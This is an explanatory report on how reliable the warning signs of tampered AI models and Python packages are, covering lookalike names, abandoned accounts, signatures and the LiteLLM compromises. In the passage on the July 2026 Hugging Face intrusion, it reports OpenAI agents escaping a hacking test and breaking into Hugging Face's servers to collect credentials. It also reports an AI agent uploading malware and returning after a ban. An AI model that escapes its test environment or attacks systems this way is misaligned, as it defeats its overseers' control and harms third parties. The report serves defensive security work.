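# Warning Signs of a Compromised AI Model or Software Dependency, and How Reliable They Are

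## What an AI system downloads, and what counts as a warning sign

The owners of a deployed AI system assemble it largely from other people's files. The biggest part is usually a pre-trained model that a company, university or hobbyist has published on a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed it in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. The system also uses software packages, often hundreds of them, most from a public registry such as PyPI, the Python Package Index. Engineers call the people, machines and files behind a system its supply chain. A part is compromised when someone along that chain has secretly added something harmful to it.

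Hardly anyone can inspect a downloaded model, because it consists of billions of numbers, and few teams read the source code of their packages. They rely instead on outward signs: an unknown publisher, a risky file format, a scanner's alert, a strange file in a package, a machine that starts behaving oddly, or a test score that drops after an update. All of these signs also occur with models and packages that are sound, and some that have been tampered with show none of them.

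### From download to running service

Suppose a team wants a model to answer customers' questions and picks one on Hugging Face. A single line of Python downloads and loads the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its configuration, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains. The model usually also comes with a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads, and often a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into one stretch of text. Any such file that the system loads is an AI artifact.

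The weights can come in several formats. Hugging Face's Transformers library uses safetensors by default, a format that stores only numbers and their descriptions. Older models often come as pickle files, which use Python's built-in format for saving objects and can run code when a program loads them. A model with an unusual design may also include its own Python code, which the library runs only if the team sets the `trust_remote_code` option.

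The team next uses pip, Python's standard installer, to install a handful of packages by name. Each package lists others it needs (its dependencies), which list their own, so a request for one package can bring in dozens that nobody on the team has heard of. By default, pip does not check for tampering, and installing a package can run code written by its author. Pip's *Secure installs* states both facts in its opening sentence. A malicious package may therefore do its damage before the team's own program starts.

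The library then reads the model files and builds the model in memory, and the service begins to answer requests. It may run for months, typically with an open internet connection and access to cloud credentials and database passwords.

### Where tampering can enter

An attacker who gains access to a publisher's account can upload files under a trusted name. One who gets into the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and releases software, can alter the product between the source code and the download. The model file can contain malicious content, and the code that loads it can have flaws that a crafted file exploits. A package installed alongside the model can also attack the system without involving the model. SLSA, a widely used framework for supply-chain security, divides the points of attack more finely, labelling them (A) to (I), and notes that every dependency has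 its own (A) to (I), as do that dependency's dependencies.

A March 2026 attack on LiteLLM went through several of these points in a row. LiteLLM is a popular package that lets a program use many language models through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran inside the project's build pipeline. The attacker then used stolen credentials to bypass the pipeline and upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

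PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM's notice says they were live for about 40 minutes. The longer figure is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would average about 3,000 a minute, and PyPI puts the package's normal rate across all versions at about 1,700.

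The safety of a model file always depends partly on the version of the program that opens it, and this loading code gets less attention than it should. Digregorio and colleagues examined loaders advertised as safe and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted model file run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library whose files describe the model in plain structured text. Similar flaws have been found in the Transformers library. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports that versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 could write Python files from a remote repository to the user's disk before asking for consent. GitLab's advisory database describes another Transformers flaw, from 2026, that let a repository's code run even when the user had explicitly turned remote code off.

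### Pinning, lock files and hashes

PyPI used the LiteLLM download figures to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. There were about 780 poisoned downloads a minute, compared with a usual 1,700 for all versions, which suggests that 40 to 50 per cent of installs did not specify a version. This estimate is rough because it assumes an ordinary day's traffic. The remedy is version pinning, which means specifying the exact version to install, so that a new release is not installed until someone chooses it. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, pinned its dependencies and was not affected. Teams that had never chosen LiteLLM could still get the poisoned version if another package they used depended on LiteLLM without pinning it.

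A version number doesn't guarantee which files a system downloads, though. Until July 2026, a publisher, or a thief with the publisher's credentials, could add new files to a years-old release on PyPI. The registry now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old, and when it announced the change it knew of no case in which anyone had used the gap (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A hash fixes the exact bytes. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte changes the hash. A lock file lists every package that a system needs, including indirect dependencies, with exact versions and hashes. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a lock file, because it records only names and versions.

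A hash protects against tampering only if the team saved it earlier on its own systems. PyPI supplies a hash with each download link, and pip checks it, but this catches only files corrupted in transfer, because anyone able to replace the file on the server could also replace the hash. Pip's hash-checking mode requires a hash for every package by default, because a single package without one would be enough to let malicious code in.

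Models can also change between downloads. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* states that its download function fetches the latest version unless told otherwise, so the same line of code can fetch different files on different days. A team can instead request a specific commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository. Models rented over the internet can change too. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that a general name such as "gpt-4o" may point to a new model at any time, while a dated name keeps pointing to the same one. *ASCENT* (2026), a research paper on language models with long inputs, provides an example of good practice. Its programs load each model from a fixed commit, recompute the hash of every weight file before loading, and stop if anything differs.

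These measures don't guarantee that a part is safe. A matching hash shows that today's file is the one the team recorded, but if that file was already poisoned, pinning keeps the poisoned version in use. Pinning also keeps old security holes in place, so the team still has to install updates. PyPI suggests waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing anything new, with exceptions for security fixes. A three-day wait would have been more than long enough to avoid the LiteLLM compromise.

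### Harm to the machine and harm to the model's behaviour

The poisoned LiteLLM versions contained ordinary malware that searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address made to look like the project's own. An attack like this leaves traces on the computer or the network, such as an unfamiliar file, a connection to an unknown address, or a later login with a stolen key, but the model may keep answering exactly as before. Deleting the package doesn't undo the theft, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

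Tampering can instead change what the model says or does. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance with agencies of seven other countries, treats this separately from malicious code in model files. The altered model may be worse at everything, biased on one subject, or have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain input, called the trigger. If only the weights were changed, no strange program starts and no connection opens, because the computer does the same kind of arithmetic for a sabotaged answer as for a normal one. The signs are in the model's outputs, and those of a backdoor may not appear until the model receives the trigger.

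So the two harms need different checks. Network monitoring can catch credential theft and testing the model's answers can catch bias, but neither can detect the other harm. Hashes are little help with a model that was already bad when its publisher released it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) makes this point about integrity checks in general. The division between the two harms isn't perfectly clean, because an attack on the machine can be hidden in the model. NCSC New Zealand also describes malware whose pieces are stored in a model's weights until a program reassembles them, while the model performs as expected.

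### How often a sign is wrong

Here, a warning sign is an observation that turns up more often on harmful parts than on harmless ones. It may turn up a thousand times more often or barely more often, and the only way to know is to count. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a check examined 10,000 model files, and someone later determined whether each was harmful.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
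|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all files that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 per cent. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful files that the check misses, 10 of 100, or 10 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that the check flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5 per cent.

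In the table, 495 of the 585 alerts are wrong, which is 85 per cent. People very often mistake the 5 per cent figure for this share. The check is fairly good, but there are so many harmless files that false alerts on a small share of them outnumber correct alerts on nearly all the harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 files were harmful, the same check would give 9 correct alerts and about 500 false ones.

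Published test results are easy to misread because test collections tend to contain a high proportion of harmful files. In *DITTO*, a study of scanners for pickle files, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 92 malicious models and 959 harmless ones, so nearly 9 per cent were malicious. The false-positive and false-negative rates from such a test may carry over to a real hub if the test files are typical, but the share of alerts that are correct will not unless a similar proportion of the hub's files is malicious.

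### Risk factors and evidence

The fact that a pickle file could hide code is a risk factor. An attacker could exploit this, but it is true of harmless pickle files too. Evidence that a particular file is malicious is something that would rarely appear in a harmless one, such as an instruction to collect passwords and send them to a stranger's server.

Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories from the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 per cent), including repositories of OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A pickle file alone is therefore not a reason to suspect malware. The hub's own scanner had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", but the researchers counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. This type of scanner can raise false alarms because it judges a file mostly by the functions it calls, and legitimate models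 sometimes need functions that attackers favour.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1 per cent) mentioned in 5,040 code repositories. This doesn't mean that 5,040 projects are infected, because a name in a program doesn't prove that anyone loads the dangerous file. The flagged model with the most mentions is a tiny one that Hugging Face itself publishes for testing software. Nguyen and colleagues note that a flagged model poses little practical risk if nobody loads it.

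What the study does show is how little stands in the way when a file is bad. Among the recurring ways in which developers used these models, the researchers found no sign of anyone verifying where the model came from, and some of the code switched on `trust_remote_code` in the very line that named the flagged model. (Their method looks for common patterns, so a few careful projects could have escaped it.)

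Risk factors and evidence of compromise call for different responses. Tan and colleagues propose a checkpoint that every outside file must pass before it enters a company's systems, with three possible outcomes: allow, quarantine or block. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signature (cryptographic proof of who approved it) and comes in a format that can run code when loaded. Both are risk factors, so the checkpoint quarantines the model. The team can then ask for a safer format or better records, or load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. If it tries to open a network connection that its task doesn't require, the team has evidence of compromise and blocks it. The design has no test results yet, and the hard part in practice will be limiting how many harmless models end up in quarantine.

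## Who published the model: names, accounts and download counts on public hubs

Like a pickle file, an unknown publisher is a risk factor, and a very common one. Many people also find a familiar name or a high download count reassuring. Attackers exploit this by registering names that look familiar and inflating download counts.

### What a model's page shows

Hugging Face doesn't require proof of good intentions to open an account, and the fact that something is hosted there is no evidence that anyone has checked it. Besides models, the hub hosts Spaces, which are small web pages and applications. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes attackers who used 3,501 Spaces to advertise fake cheats for computer games. At least one of the installers they offered contained a program that steals passwords.

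Each model has a two-part name, with the account before the slash and the model after it, as in the made-up example AIOrg/Translator_v1. No two accounts can have the same name at the same time, but an account can give its model almost any name, so the part after the slash is not evidence of who made it.

| Item | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | The person who registered it | Someone with access to this account published the files |
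| Verified organisation | A check by the hub | The account belongs to the organisation it names |
| Age and upload history | The hub's records | How long the account has existed, but not whether the same people still control it |
| Downloads | An automatic count | How often people or programs requested the files |
| Likes | Other accounts | How many accounts clicked a button |
| Model card | The publisher | What the publisher chose to write |

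Account verification is the only one of these signs where the hub vouches for the publisher's real-world identity. It doesn't cover the files, so someone who steals the account's password can still upload a malicious model under the verified name.

A model card is a model's documentation page. A good one gives the model's provenance, meaning who made it, from what source and by what process. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) concluded that Hugging Face's protections, including verification and model cards, were incomplete or not widely adopted. Because publishers describe their own models, the information on a card could be missing or wrong.

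That study is now old, and recent counts of how many models lack an identifiable maker or a stated source are hard to find. Such a count would be useful because it would closely approximate the false-positive rate of treating missing provenance as a warning sign. Nearly all models are harmless, so if 60 per cent of models on the hub lacked this information, about 60 per cent of the harmless ones would lack it too.

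### Lookalike names

Typosquatting means registering a name that people will mistake for a well-known one, often because it differs by a letter or two. Criminals have done this with software packages for years, and on model hubs they can also imitate the publisher. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face organisations whose names resemble or exactly match those of known companies. An exact match is possible if the real company never opened an account.

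In 2025, researchers at two Chinese universities compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded. They found 1,574 possible cases of typosquatting, of which about 160 (10.4 per cent) had suspicious or harmful characteristics. They also examined 127,011 organisation names and found 302 that looked like squatting, of which about 15 (4.8 per cent) showed clear malicious intent.

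About nine in ten of the flagged models therefore showed nothing suspicious beyond the name. That isn't surprising, since people who adapt a well-known model or convert it to another format tend to keep most of its name. Still, a sign that is right one time in ten is a strong one when harmful models are so rare overall, and it picked out only about one model in 650, few enough for people to look at each one. (The "suspicious" group may include models that contain no malware, so one in ten is probably generous.)

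The comparison is likely to miss imitations of new releases, because a model that came out last month is unlikely to be among the 100 most downloaded. New releases are also attractive to imitate, because people are searching for them and don't yet know which account is real.

### The fake OpenAI release

In April 2026, OpenAI announced Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1*, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which was by then the top trending repository on the site.

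HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) gives the first-hand account. The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including its link to a genuine OpenAI document. The only change was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it directly. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message.

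As the copied link shows, a model card is poor evidence of who published a model, because anyone can link from a fake page to OpenAI's website. A link from OpenAI's website to the repository is better evidence, since only OpenAI can put it there. A user who follows the link in the company's own announcement is much safer than one who starts from the hub's search results or trending list.

The repository reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that HiddenLayer calls "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but 10 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns. 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits. This is convincing evidence that the likes were inflated, but HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so it is unclear how many of those were fake.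 A top place on the trending list would also have brought in real people. The number of victims could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands.

Some of the same accounts also followed another publisher, `anthfu`, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. These contained a nearly identical malicious script and had names borrowed from well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Checking who likes and follows a publisher can therefore reveal a fake that isn't apparent from the totals, although few teams would check this before downloading.

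### The fake Qwen2 models

Qwen2 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers often use very small models to check that a server is set up correctly, and in September 2026 someone began uploading fake ones under the Qwen2 name. The security company Pluto Security uncovered the campaign and counted 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026).

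Nearly nine in ten of those downloads (28,412 by 28 October) were of a single repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, which contained no model. If a user had switched on `trust_remote_code`, a script in the repository installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency and disguised it as part of the operating system. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not flag the repository. A person who opened the file list would have had a good chance of noticing that the weights were missing, but could not have learned this from the download count.

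Pluto's researchers caution that not every download led to an infection, because many users would have left remote code off and some downloads may have been automatic. But there is evidence that the script ran on real machines. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and the researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator stepped in.

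After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. In November, a separate attacker, an AI agent, returned under a new name five hours after its first upload, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Because banned attackers can return so easily, many harmful models will come from new accounts with little history, but many harmless ones will too, since every honest publisher also starts with a new account.

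### Abandoned account names

Even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong publisher. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old model's full name, and any program that still uses that name will download the replacement. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what an attacker could do with this.

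If a publisher deletes its account without transferring its models, programs that use them stop working, and someone will probably look into it. A transfer is more dangerous because nothing breaks. For example, if a company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so customers' programs keep working and nobody updates them. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers the name, the stranger's upload takes priority over the redirect, and the customers' programs start loading the stranger's model without interruption.

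Saraf and Balassiano examined Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models to their customers. Both listed several models whose author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each service, the researchers registered one of the missing account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to them. Both times, they gained access to the environment where the service ran the model. On Vertex AI, this was an isolated container with limited reach.

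Vertex AI had put a green tick beside such models. The tick meant Google had confirmed that the model could run on the service, but a customer could easily have taken it as an endorsement of the author. The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed.

Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to models by names a stranger could claim. This figure measures exposure rather than harm, since their takeovers were tests and they describe no real attack of this kind. In September 2025, they wrote that the underlying risk remained.

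A team can check its own programs for this problem by looking up every model name they contain, including those in default settings and example code. A missing author account is a warning, and so is a redirect to a different account when the old one no longer exists. Both signs disappear once someone registers the old account name, because the page then loads normally. Requesting a fixed commit hash gives better protection, because the download then fails instead of fetching the new owner's files. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the model, then keeping a copy in the team's own storage.

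A name mix-up can cause a program that is meant to load a model from its own disk to load a stranger's model from the hub instead. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes this attack, which affects programs that load local models carelessly. It builds on dependency confusion, an older attack in which an installer looks for a company's private package and picks up a public one with the same name.

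### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Everything on a model's page, including the account name, is only as trustworthy as the hub's own computers. In July 2026 an intruder got into some of Hugging Face's computers. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the system that processes uploaded data and run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

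The intruder was a system of AI agents acting without human direction. Hugging Face did not know at first which model powered it. OpenAI later reported that the agents were its own and had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company had been unaware of what they were doing.

Hugging Face says it found no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. It makes a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it says it checked and found clean. The difference makes sense because a company knows what its own packages should contain but has no such reference for millions of models that other people upload and change.

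Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company's later investigation also found no unauthorised change to its code or release process. Dubach cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder lacked the access to release one. The independent analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research is of limited help here because it concentrates on how the agents worked together.

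The evidence suggests that no public model was altered, but it comes mainly from Hugging Face's examination of its own records. Teams that saved hashes of their model files before July can check for themselves by downloading the same commit again and comparing the hashes.

### How much weight the publisher deserves

An unverified publisher is weak evidence that a model is harmful, because nearly all models come from unverified publishers and most of those publishers are harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hub holds 1,000,000 models, of which 950,000 come from unverified accounts, and that 100 models are harmful, of which 99 come from unverified accounts. A model picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If its publisher is unverified, the chance rises only to about 1 in 9,600, even though unverified accounts published nearly all the harmful models. If its publisher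 is verified, the chance falls to 1 in 50,000.

In this example, the presence of a badge is much more informative than its absence. The real figures are unknown, but harmful models seem to be very rare. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five among 3,273,389 public repositories, although the findings concern one file format and the true number must be higher. Blocking every unverified publisher would stop most attacks of the kinds described above, but it would also reject an enormous number of sound models. Some banks and hospitals might accept that. For most teams, it makes more sense to treat an unknown publisher as a reason to look at the files.

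A mismatch between the account and the model is a much better warning sign. If a model has the name of a famous company's product but the account has no visible link to that company, someone may simply have adapted or converted the original, and the model card should say so and name the original. There is no good explanation for a card that presents the model as the company's own release, as the fake Privacy Filter's did. Instructions to run a script or turn on `trust_remote_code` are a further warning sign, though genuine models sometimes need remote code too.

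Short-term popularity is weak evidence of safety, because the fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the trending list in less than a day. Steady use over several years is stronger evidence, because it is harder to fake and crude malware would probably have been discovered in that time. Even so, it only supports the versions that people actually used, and LiteLLM was already popular when its poisoned versions appeared. A team that trusts a model because of its record should therefore pin the commit that has that record.

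Account verification identifies the account's owner but doesn't show who uploaded a particular file. A cryptographic signature can tie the exact file to a key that the hub doesn't control, which would help if an attacker took over the account or the hub itself.

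## Signatures and build records: what they prove and what their absence means

A signer creates a digital signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If even one byte of the signed data changes, the check fails. The mathematics is reliable, and attackers rarely try to break it. Instead, they steal the private key, take over an account that is allowed to sign, or count on users not checking whose signature it is.

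### How to sign and check a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a project called Model Signing, which released its first stable version in 2025. A model is usually a folder of files, so the tool signs the whole folder at once.

1. It computes a hash of every file, including the configuration and any code.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list and signs the list. One short signature can then cover hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Including the names prevents an attacker from swapping two files.
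3. It attaches evidence of who the signer is, such as a certificate for a company's email address or for an automated build system.
4. If the signer uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the tool also records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user runs the tool on the downloaded copy. It recomputes the hashes, checks the signature on the list, and compares the signer with the one the user named. An extra file that isn't on the list should also cause a failure, because an added Python script can be as dangerous as an altered one.

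Model Signing also accepts ordinary keys that a publisher creates and stores. However, a thief who copies the private key can sign anything until someone notices, and users need a trustworthy way to learn which public key is the publisher's.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The signer's software creates a new key pair, and the signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and expires after about ten minutes. The software signs the list and deletes the private key. Users can still check the signature years later because the log entry shows that the list was signed while the certificate was valid.

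The log is designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry without being detected. It repeatedly combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until a single hash remains, which depends on every entry. Proving that one entry is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is roughly a billion. The log does not screen out malicious entries. Its main use is to let publishers monitor it for signatures made in their name that they don't recognize.

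### How PyPI records who published a package

PyPI uses the same technology for software packages, together with a system called Trusted Publishing. A project's maintainers register with PyPI the code repository and workflow that may publish its releases. A workflow is a file of instructions that GitHub runs automatically. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that identifies the workflow and its repository. If the token matches the registered details, PyPI issues an upload credential that lasts 15 minutes.

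With Trusted Publishing, a project has no permanent upload password for a thief to find. The attackers in the March 2026 LiteLLM incident used a stolen PyPI token. PyPI later recommended Trusted Publishing to the project, which adopted it.

Trusted Publishing controls uploads, while an attestation leaves a signed record that users can check later. A typical attestation appears on Neul Labs' PyPI page *High-performance Rust acceleration for LiteLLM*, which describes a third-party add-on. The attestation gives the package file's name and hash, and lists the publisher as the workflow `publish.yml` in the repository `neul-labs/fast-litellm`. This type of attestation doesn't list the source code that went into the file.

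PyPI verifies an attestation when it receives the file. Users can check it themselves with a separate tool, `pypi-attestations`, but they have to specify the repository they expect.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the file is byte-for-byte identical to the one that was signed, and that the signer controlled a particular key or account at the time. If an automated pipeline signed the file, it also proves that a run of a specific workflow in a specific repository produced the signature.

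A valid signature does not prove that the file is harmless. The signer may be malicious, may have had their signing key stolen, or may have signed a poisoned file in good faith. For example, a company that trains a model on sabotaged data and then signs it produces a valid signature on a backdoored model.

A signature also proves very little unless the user knows whose it is. Anyone with an email account can get a Sigstore certificate, so the people behind the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter could have signed their repository. The signature would have been valid, and verification would have failed only for users who required the signer to be OpenAI. Users need to get the expected identity from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the publisher's website or the attestations on releases from previous years.

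### When a missing signature matters

Attestations on PyPI became the default only on 29 October 2024, and only for projects that use Trusted Publishing through the standard GitHub publishing tool. The programmer Simon Willison reported that roughly 20,000 packages could then attest without changing anything. That was less than 4 per cent of the well over half a million packages PyPI hosted at the time, and the figure includes packages that could attest but had not yet done so. The share is probably higher now, particularly among popular packages. PyPI's developers set up a public tracker for the 360 most downloaded packages.

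Signed models are almost certainly rarer. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but an ordinary Hugging Face repository has no signature that users can check with the Model Signing tool.

When so few publishers sign, a missing signature is almost useless as a warning. Suppose 4 per cent of harmless packages have attestations and no harmful ones do. Every harmful package then lacks an attestation, but so do 96 per cent of harmless ones, so a missing attestation is only about 1.04 times (1 ÷ 0.96) as common among harmful packages. If 20 per cent of harmless packages had attestations, the ratio would still be only 1.25.

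A missing signature means something different when a project has always signed its releases and suddenly stops. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of projects that attest nearly every release publishes 1,000,000 releases in total. Of these, 100 are malicious, and half of those have no attestation because they bypass the official pipeline. Among the harmless releases, 1 in 200 lacks an attestation for some innocent reason.

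| | No attestation | Attestation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious releases | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless releases | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

About 1 per cent of the releases without an attestation are malicious, a hundred times the rate among all releases (0.01 per cent), but 99 in 100 alarms raised by a missing attestation would be false. A maintainer may have uploaded an urgent fix by hand, or the project may have changed its publishing tool. The sensible response is to hold the update back and ask the project, which takes little effort if it happens once in 200 releases.

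The attackers in March bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their LiteLLM versions directly. If LiteLLM had already been attesting its releases, those versions would have stood out immediately because they had no attestations. But half of the malicious releases in the table have valid attestations, and LiteLLM published a malicious release with a valid attestation seven months later.

### The LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026

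LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, and the changes were in place when the second attack came. The project moved its release instructions to a separate repository, adopted Trusted Publishing, and began signing its Docker images with Sigstore's tool Cosign, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the incident (Park, 2026).

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by two LiteLLM staff members, is the fullest account. On 27 May 2026, someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit, and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

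On 10 October an attacker used it to get into the Agent Platform. The platform held a GitHub access token so that its agents could submit their work. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted its permissions, so when the attacker copied it, they gained owner-level access to every repository. GitHub normally requires a second proof of identity before sensitive changes, but not for tokens of this kind.

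The attacker then created temporary branches in internal repositories and ran workflows there that sent out any secrets within reach, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) puts this at 22:11 to 22:12 UTC on the same day, and adds that the attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later. (Early reports blamed logs from an exposed LiteLLM server for the first stolen token. Jensen and Wang's later account replaces that explanation.)

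On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the genuine `BerriAI/litellm` with one added hyphen. The attacker first tried to get the change approved in the normal way, presumably to avoid attention, but the repository's strict approval rules prevented it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

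The attacker should still have faced one obstacle, because a LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the office-device rule anyway, though this would have left more traces in the logs.

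| Time (UTC), 21 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the release pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | It publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting records of the pipeline runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
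| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | The last malicious images disappear from Docker Hub |

The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes. An outsider spotted it within half an hour, but LiteLLM's staff didn't know about it until most of the remaining time had passed. It was not yet 6 a.m. on the US west coast, and the Docker images stayed up for another hour while the company woke the people who could remove them.

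The package contained start-up files that stole credentials and opened a backdoor. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Park cautions that this count includes automatic copies by mirrors and build systems, so the number of infected machines is unknown. Some credentials were certainly stolen, because about four and a half hours after the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

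### Which repository the attestation named

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so a user who checked the attestation would have wanted to know whether it named the genuine repository or the lookalike.

An attestation names the repository whose workflow published the package. For LiteLLM, that is probably `BerriAI/project-releaser`, rather than `BerriAI/litellm` or `Berri-AI/litellm`. The PyPI page for version 1.83.8, from April 2026, lists the publisher as the workflow `publish-litellm.yml` in that repository. LiteLLM had kept its release instructions separate from its code since the spring.

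PyPI has removed version 1.107.0, so we have to infer what its attestation contained. Jensen and Wang write that the attacker altered the "project releaser repository" and let the normal process publish the release. PyPI accepts a Trusted Publishing upload only from the workflow the project has registered. Unless LiteLLM moved its release workflow between April and October, the attestation on the malicious version named `BerriAI/project-releaser`, as the attestations on legitimate versions did.

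A check pinned to that repository would then have passed. A check pinned to `BerriAI/litellm`, where the code is, would have failed, but it would also have failed for 1.83.8, so a cautious user who had pinned it there would probably have changed the setting or turned the check off long before October. The lookalike repository was only an input to the build, and PyPI's standard attestation doesn't record inputs.

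Trusted Publishing improves security by removing the stored upload password, but it lets whoever controls the repository publish. An attacker with the right GitHub accounts can therefore publish without PyPI credentials. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* claims that with Trusted Publishing "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package", but the LiteLLM case shows that this isn't always true.

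### Checks that could have caught it

Sigstore's certificates for GitHub workflows also record the exact commit the workflow ran from. The attacker had to add a commit to the release repository, so a check that allowed only a known commit would have rejected version 1.107.0. It would also reject the first release after every legitimate edit to the release instructions. A large company that depends heavily on one package might tolerate that, but hardly anyone checks releases this way.

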